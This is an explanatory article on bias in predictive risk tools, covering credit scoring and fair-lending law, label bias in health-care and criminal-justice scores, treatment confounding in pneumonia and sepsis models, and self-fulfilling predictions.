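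The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a trait such as sex. Disparate impact is when a neutral-looking policy produces unequal outcomes for a protected group, which has traditionally been lawful if the lender has a good business reason. The regulator ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications and found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

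The couples who complained had usually assumed that spouses who share their money would get the same terms, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had a single card.

The regulator's finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar credit records, but much weaker evidence that the records themselves are fair to women. If husbands more often put their names on the mortgage, wives will have thinner records, and comparing people with similar records cannot detect that disadvantage. The regulator did not claim that the records were fair. It called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and wrote that credit scoring and the laws on it needed modernising. It also criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

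### Earnest and the school default rate

Until September 2017, the lender Earnest Operations used a more obvious proxy when it scored people who wanted to refinance their student loans. Its model included the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the share of a college's borrowers who default. A graduate with a good income and a clean record got a lower score if her former classmates had defaulted.

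The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement Earnest signed with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in July 2025, records the state's allegation that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The state also alleged that Earnest's staff had used their own judgment to choose variables and weights they thought would predict default, and that the company had never tested the model for disparate impact.

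Earnest denied breaking any law but agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the default rate and a school's rank as inputs, and to test its models every year. The settlement also covered other practices, including automatically refusing applicants without at least a green card. Because the case never went to trial, the harm remains an allegation. The published document does not report how many applicants were harmed or whether the default rate improved predictions, so outsiders cannot judge how much accuracy Earnest lost by dropping it.

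### US lending law in late 2026

Deleting race from a model protects a lender against most claims of disparate treatment. Disparate-impact law covered cases where features such as the school default rate unintentionally reproduce a racial gap. The federal government has now abandoned the disparate-impact approach for lending in general.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the consumer law group NCLC, explains that Regulation B, which implements the Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, deleted the test. Under the new rule, which the CFPB summarises in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau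 argues that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to an action's effects. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

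Courts may still disagree with the bureau. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against the rule, seeking to overturn it, their lawyers announced (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule also leaves other laws in place, including the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on disparate impact (KPMG, 2026, *CFPB Final Rules*). Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

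New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rule since late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block it. The industry argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The difficulty is real, because a lender that changes its model to narrow a racial gap in its approvals has acted with race in mind, even if race is not one of the inputs.

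For now, a lender's duties depend on the loan and the state. Massachusetts based its case against Earnest partly on the federal Act, so if the courts accept the CFPB's reading, a similar case would have to rest on state law alone.

### Exclude it, include it, or keep it for testing

People can argue for excluding a trait without claiming that this makes a tool more accurate. Many think it is wrong to judge people by their membership in a group they did not choose, and Loomis appealed to this view when he cited the Oklahoma beer law. Some researchers also try to remove the trait's indirect effects through other features. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object that this requires saying clearly what would have happened if a person's race had been different, which may be impossible. In many situations, one well-known version of the idea permits only a tool that makes the same decision about everyone.

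The case for including a trait is that people with the same risk should get the same decision. Leaving the trait out prevents this when risks differ between groups, and in the diabetes example it gave worse advice to patients in every group. But including the trait helps only if the label is sound, because a tool trained on a biased label will learn the bias more precisely if it also receives the trait. A race term can also stay in use for years while nobody knows what it measures, as happened with the kidney equations.

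In US lending, Regulation B lets a statistically sound credit score use an applicant's age, as long as it does not count being 62 or older against her. COMPAS relies heavily on age, and this has drawn less protest than race or sex, perhaps because most people pass through every age in turn. Using age can still put people at a disadvantage, as it has for younger patients waiting for a liver in Britain.

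A third position is to keep the trait out of decisions but record it for testing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend checking calibration by group whether or not the tool uses the trait, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office required Earnest to run annual tests. One obstacle is missing data, since Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Lenders can infer race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, but this introduces errors.

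The choice of fairness standard also matters. Under the diabetes model that included race, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had a predicted risk above the 1.5% threshold. Treating this gap as bias and testing 85% of each group instead would mean testing white patients with a risk of only 1% and refusing Asian patients with a risk of just under 2.5%. The dispute over COMPAS arose from a similar conflict between two reasonable standards.

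If testing shows that a score overstates women's risk, the designers can add sex, look for the missing fact that explains the difference, or accept the error. Finding the missing fact is the best option when it is possible, as it was for kidney tests with cystatin C. Nobody has found an equivalent for recidivism, so the case for using sex there is stronger than the case for using race in a kidney test. Courts that use a recidivism score without sex will keep overstating the risk of many women.

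## When the tool predicts a stand-in for what matters

Better features help only if the tool predicts the right outcome. Hospitals want to know who is ill, but insurers record spending. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but police record arrests. When the gap between what is recorded and what matters is wider for some people than for others, which is called label bias, the tool reproduces that disparity in its scores.

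### A score for extra care

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial scores to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

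The score's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th.

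Spending seemed a reasonable thing to predict. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurers already record every payment, and sicker patients cost more on average. Other developers had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial tool's inputs, label and results together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They ran a calibration check by race, but with health in place of the label. If R is the score and H is the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, a tool without racial bias should satisfy

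E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Since a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, the researchers also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

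The researchers then ran the same check on spending and found little difference between Black and white patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that tested its tool for racial bias in the usual way, by comparing scores with the spending the tool was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

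Both results can hold because Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, but one will receive $12,000 of care next year and the other $10,200. A perfect forecast of spending would rank the second patient lower, so improving its accuracy would not help her. The group averages don't show this difference because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients.

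Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and time off work, which affect poorer patients most. They also cite evidence of distrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The kinds of spending differed too. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit illness being treated late.

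### What a different label would change

To measure how much the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated removing it. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

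This widely quoted figure measures how far the score was from treating equally sick patients equally. It is not a forecast of what a better tool would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no tool knows in advance, and moved places only from white patients to Black patients.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new tools on the same features, again without race, and changed only the label. They used two-thirds of the patients for training and tested the tools on the rest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each tool ranked in the top 3%.

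| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each tool does best on its own label, and all three do fairly well on every outcome. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one, so a developer who looked only at the middle columns could wrongly treat the choice of label as a technical detail. Switching from total costs to chronic conditions selects a group with about a quarter less spending and 40% more illness, and a health system has to decide whether its programme is meant to target spending or illness.

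Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same number of places at random among patients with similar scores. Giving the places to the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The score clearly did harm in one sense, by ranking healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients for extra care. It is less certain how much anyone's health suffered. The researchers ruled out a large effect of the programme on the same year's health measures, so missing a place probably harmed patients' health either gradually or modestly.

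### The developer's response

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the tool. The company repeated the test on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same features and training method. In this test on existing records, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In October 2019 they were still working to include the improvement in a future version. The researchers took no payment from the company.

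*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes another hospital tool, which predicted how long patients would stay so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon and free up beds. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so the tool would have directed help away from them. The project ended before the tool was used on patients.

### Arrest as a label for crime

The health-care researchers could replace spending with a better measure because hospitals also keep records of illness. Nobody keeps a record of all crime, so a court that wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend usually has to rely on a tool that predicts arrest.

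An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or the police notice it, and officers then identify a suspect and decide to act. How likely each step is depends on the type of crime and where it happens. Drug buyers and sellers, for example, rarely call the police, so drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look.

Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, describe how far arrests can diverge from drug use. In 1980, police arrested Black juveniles for drug offences slightly less often than white juveniles. By 1990, the rate for Black juveniles was six times as high. Yet in surveys of final-year high school students, Black students reported less drug use than white students in every year from 1975 to 2010. Among people of all ages, a higher share of Black respondents than white respondents reported recent use in 2009 (10.9% versus 8.9%), but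 that gap is far smaller than the one in arrests, where the Black rate has averaged about 4.5 times the white rate since 1990.

Drug arrests depend on more than drug use, since police also target sellers and certain neighbourhoods. Mitchell and Caudy therefore used data on individuals to test several explanations for the racial gap in arrests. They found that differences in drug offending, other offending and neighbourhood type did not account for the gap, and concluded that bias in enforcement fitted the evidence best. Surveys of drug use rely on honest answers, but honesty would have to differ enormously between groups to produce a gap this large.

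The case for using arrests is stronger for violent crime, because victims often see the offender and police have less freedom to ignore a serious assault. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared US arrests with a national survey in which victims described their attackers. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault combined, Black people made up 36% of both the offenders victims described and the people arrested. The white shares were 44% and 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hispanic people made up a larger share of arrests than of offenders, though victims may not always have known an attacker's ethnicity.

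Arrest can be a poor label for individuals even when national totals match. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents reported to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The table shows the share that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
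| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

These gaps run opposite to the one in drug arrests. Much of the difference comes from geography. In Tennessee, police in Memphis made an arrest for 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for half of the state's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

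Beck's figures are compatible with this. In serious violent crimes that victims reported to police, 43% of offenders were Black, compared with 36% of arrestees, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A tool trained on arrests for violence would therefore tend to understate the risk posed by people in places like Memphis, whatever their race. It would also understate the risk of a new sexual offence, since most reported rapes lead to no arrest. A tool trained on drug arrests would probably overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, so no single correction for race would fix both tools.

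Under 5% of arrests are for serious violent crime, while more than 80% are for drug violations and low-level offences such as disorderly conduct, according to Vera Institute of Justice figures reported by The Intercept (2019). A tool that predicts any new arrest therefore mostly predicts arrests for offences where police have the most discretion. How police use that discretion also changes over time. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* reports that drug arrest rates fell by about half between 2019 and 2024. Unless drug offending also halved, the same behaviour now produces fewer positive labels.

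Researchers know little about how much of this bias reaches the scores. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed a large literature on arrest as a measure of crime and found that few researchers had tried to measure the resulting bias in risk tools. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure this bias by estimating the offences that arrest records miss. Until such estimates are reliable, good calibration for arrests, as COMPAS had in Broward County, shows only that a score predicts arrests equally well for each group.

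### When another feature makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when the label is biased, adding a feature can improve a tool's prediction of the label but worsen its prediction of the target outcome. So a common response to a weak prediction, giving the tool every available feature and assuming it will ignore the useless ones, can backfire.

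They use neighbourhood as their example. In an invented version, two men were each arrested twice last year, but one lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences and the other where they make one for a quarter. Men in both areas commit six offences a year on average. Each man's offending next year will be halfway between that average and his own level last year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
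|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Suppose two men have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area and committed fewer offences to build up that record. A tool that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. If it also uses neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the man in the heavily policed area. A judge who reads the score as a risk of crime would then detain the wrong man, because he will commit fewer offences than the other.

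The general condition compares people who are alike on all the features the tool already has. If, among them, the new feature is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the target outcome, or the reverse, the tool will predict the target outcome better without it. For a tool that is linear in the new feature, the result has a simple form. Let X be the existing features, Z the new one, Y the target outcome and c the weight the tool gives to Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error in predicting Y by

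c² Var(Z | X) − 2c Cov(Z, Y | X)

The tool fits c to the label, so c is positive when Z is associated with more arrests. If Z is associated with less crime, the covariance is negative and both terms increase the error. If Z is unrelated to crime among otherwise similar people, the error still rises because Z adds irrelevant variation to the predictions.

A feature makes the score worse if its covariances with the label and the target outcome have opposite signs, but even a genuine sign of risk can make the score worse. The formula implies that the error also rises if Z is positively correlated with both outcomes but its covariance with the target outcome is less than half its covariance with the label.

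Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model of arrests and behaviour, in which every quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Heavier policing and worse behaviour each raise arrests by 0.4 per unit, past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Working through their equations gives these typical errors (root mean squared errors, where lower is better):

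| Prediction uses | Error for future arrests | Error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.914 | 1.068 |

Adding neighbourhood looks like a clear improvement in tests on arrests, but it makes the tool worse at predicting behaviour than giving everybody the same score. If neighbourhood does affect behaviour, the feature is less harmful, but in this model it helps only once that effect reaches about 0.38, almost as large as the effect of policing on arrests.

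Whether real courts are in this position depends on facts that are hard to observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the crimes. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A designer cannot tell which is true from the arrest data alone, and so has to argue for an assumption about unrecorded crime.

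The health data allow a more direct test, because they include a measure of illness. The researchers trained two tools to predict medical spending, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One tool used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller tool found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. This shows that dropping features can partly make up for a bad label, although the experiment does not show which of the 22 features made the larger tool worse.

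Features that reflect use of health care deserve particular suspicion. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None has much to do with strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who often see a doctor, and those people are also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

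None of this applies if the label differs from the target outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that more information then helps, or at least does no harm. The usual advice to add data is therefore sound for some tools, but a developer cannot know which ones without understanding how their labels came about.

### Choosing a label

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The hospital case shows why, since the score passed the standard check. But the case also suggests a practical way to choose a label before anyone uses the tool.

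The first step is to write down the target outcome in words, without reference to the data. "Patients whose chronic illnesses are likely to get worse without help" is a different target from "patients who will be expensive", and a health system that wants both should say how much each matters. The description should also include how far ahead to look, because a label can cover too short a period. A British liver-transplant score, for example, counted only five years of survival.

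The developers can then list every recorded quantity that might stand in for the target and note what must happen before each one is recorded. A patient must obtain care before there is any spending to record, and police must act before there is an arrest. Guerdan and colleagues give other common pairs of target and stand-in, such as job performance and a supervisor's review. If one of these steps is easier for some groups than for others, the label is probably biased, and the developers can often predict in which direction.

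Next, they can train one tool for each candidate label, keep everything else the same, and compare the people each tool selects. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with their three labels. If all the tools select nearly the same people, the choice of label matters little. If the lists differ, the patients who appear on only one of them are worth examining. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, as the similar middle columns in the hospital table showed.

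The last step is to test each tool against an outcome that was not used to train it, ideally one that depends on different institutions. The hospital study used blood tests, which do not depend on how much a hospital charged, although patients who never see a doctor have no results. When collecting a better outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a sample. A few thousand cases may be enough to compare several tools, even if they are too few to train one.

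Courts cannot measure offending directly, the way a blood test can measure illness. They could compare arrest-based scores with victim surveys or defendants' confidential reports, but victim surveys do not identify individual offenders, and people may not admit to crimes. The best option may be to simulate offending under a range of assumptions about policing and see whether the same label and features perform well under all of them. If they do not, a court that uses the score is relying on one of those assumptions, and defendants have good reason to ask which one.

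## Past treatments and past decisions hidden in the data

A label can mislead even when it matches the target outcome exactly. Death is a clear outcome, but whether a patient died depends partly on how her doctors treated her. Missing a court date is nearly as clear, but nobody can observe whether a defendant who was jailed until trial would have missed one. A tool trained on such records without accounting for these earlier decisions can give dangerous advice.

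### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. On another, the difference was only about 0.02.

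The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the others. A tool that had learned this pattern could have recommended treating them at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

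The omitted-variable bias formula shows how leaving out a treatment can flip the sign of a risk factor's coefficient. In an invented example, asthma raises the risk of death by 6 percentage points (β = 6), and intensive care lowers it by 10 (γ = −10). Patients with asthma are 70 percentage points more likely than others to receive intensive care (δ = 0.7). A model that includes asthma but not intensive care gives asthma a coefficient of 6 + (−10 × 0.7) = −1, so asthma appears to lower the risk of death by 1 percentage point.

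| | Share in intensive care | Risk without it | Risk with it | Average risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 20% | 13% | 3% | 11% |
| Asthma | 90% | 19% | 9% | 10% |

The 10% forecast is accurate for an asthma patient who gets the usual intensive care. If a hospital sends her home because of that forecast, her risk is 19%. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because most of the asthma patients in those records also went to intensive care.

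The neural networks harmed no one because the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues stress that the team could have dealt with the asthma problem but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody could have detected this by inspecting its thousands of weights. Logistic regression had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see that weight and change it.

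### Repairing the asthma model

The builders could repair the model in several ways, all of which require knowledge from outside the data. They could delete the asthma feature. In the invented example, if one patient in ten has asthma, the model would then give everyone a risk of 10.9%, which is still far too low for an asthma patient at home. Deleting the feature may not remove the pattern, since one of the project's datasets also included wheezing, which could partly indicate asthma. The builders could instead set the asthma weight by hand, but they would need a doctor's judgment to choose its size.

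A more ambitious repair is to record who received intensive care and have the model estimate each patient's risk without it. Van Geloven and colleagues call this prediction under interventions and recommend it for any model that will guide a treatment decision. In the invented example, this gives asthma its correct weight of +6. But the method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and survival. Real doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, partly because of signs missing from the data, so intensive care could look harmful, as blood-pressure tablets did in the New Zealand heart model.

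Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, looked for such patterns in four sets of hospital data. They found risk factors that appeared protective because patients who had them received more aggressive treatment, and sudden jumps in the risk of death near round numbers that doctors use as cut-offs. The jumps are especially good evidence that treatment is the cause, because a blood test passing a round number may abruptly change a doctor's decision but does not abruptly change the patient's body. Outcomes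 had improved over decades as medical practice changed, which weakened these distortions but did not remove them.

The same problem can affect tools in everyday use. British family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people in the data later took statins, and a doctor who relies on the score may decide that the patient doesn't need them. The researchers describe this as a risk and do not report that it harmed any patient.

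### The Epic Sepsis Model

The pneumonia models lacked information about treatment, while a sepsis model had the opposite problem because it used treatment as a feature. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

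Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic's own figure. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Liu and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. So in every 1,000 stays, the model flagged about 180 patients and caught about 23 of the 70 who developed sepsis.

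Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code usually means that doctors recognised the illness and treated it. A model that has their antibiotic orders among its inputs should predict such cases fairly easily.

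This raised the question of whether the alerts merely followed doctors' suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that someone already suspects sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition. They then discarded the model's later predictions in stages.

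| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the patients had sepsis, so the bottom row is no better than picking patients at random. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic's spokesperson replied that other hospitals, with different ways of working, had published evidence that the model helped patients.

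The figure of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. Early predictions rest on fewer test results, which would make any model less accurate. The researchers also used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off point. A patient who never had sepsis or any of these orders could accumulate scores until discharge, often for several days, while a sepsis patient might have only a few hours to reach a high score. But neither problem justifies relying on the 0.87, most of which came from predictions made too late to be of much use.

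### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this version so far, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Its AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. The criticism that the alerts merely follow doctors is therefore much weaker for this version.

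False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises studies that use only one summary score per patient, such as the highest. When Wong and colleagues instead judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

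Treatment can still affect these results in two ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the new version's features include the drugs staff give. The label also depends on treatment, because the study counted an infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. Their hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts, so doctors' behaviour probably changed little.

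A model that predicts the sepsis label several hours early could still be later than a doctor. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the sepsis definition that many models learn to predict.

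Whether the original model harmed patients is disputed. It missed many cases and raised many false alarms, but neither Michigan study measured how patients would have fared without it. Epic points to hospitals that reported benefits. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to show whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

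### Predictions that make themselves come true

A sepsis alert that creates the case it predicts is a mild example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can harm patients and score better in tests because of that harm.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

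Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without it. The model learns from the old records to predict survival rates of 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones.

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
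|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model (only slow tumours treated) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |

The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more patients with low scores have died, counting survivors as the positive cases and ties as half. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

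A model that helps patients can also score worse once it is in use. Suppose the same hospital had been treating nobody, then used the model to start treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they were at high risk. Survival in that group would rise from 20 to 40, but the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. The hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation. Their result covers a simple setting in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and nothing else has changed.

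| Who now gets treatment | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

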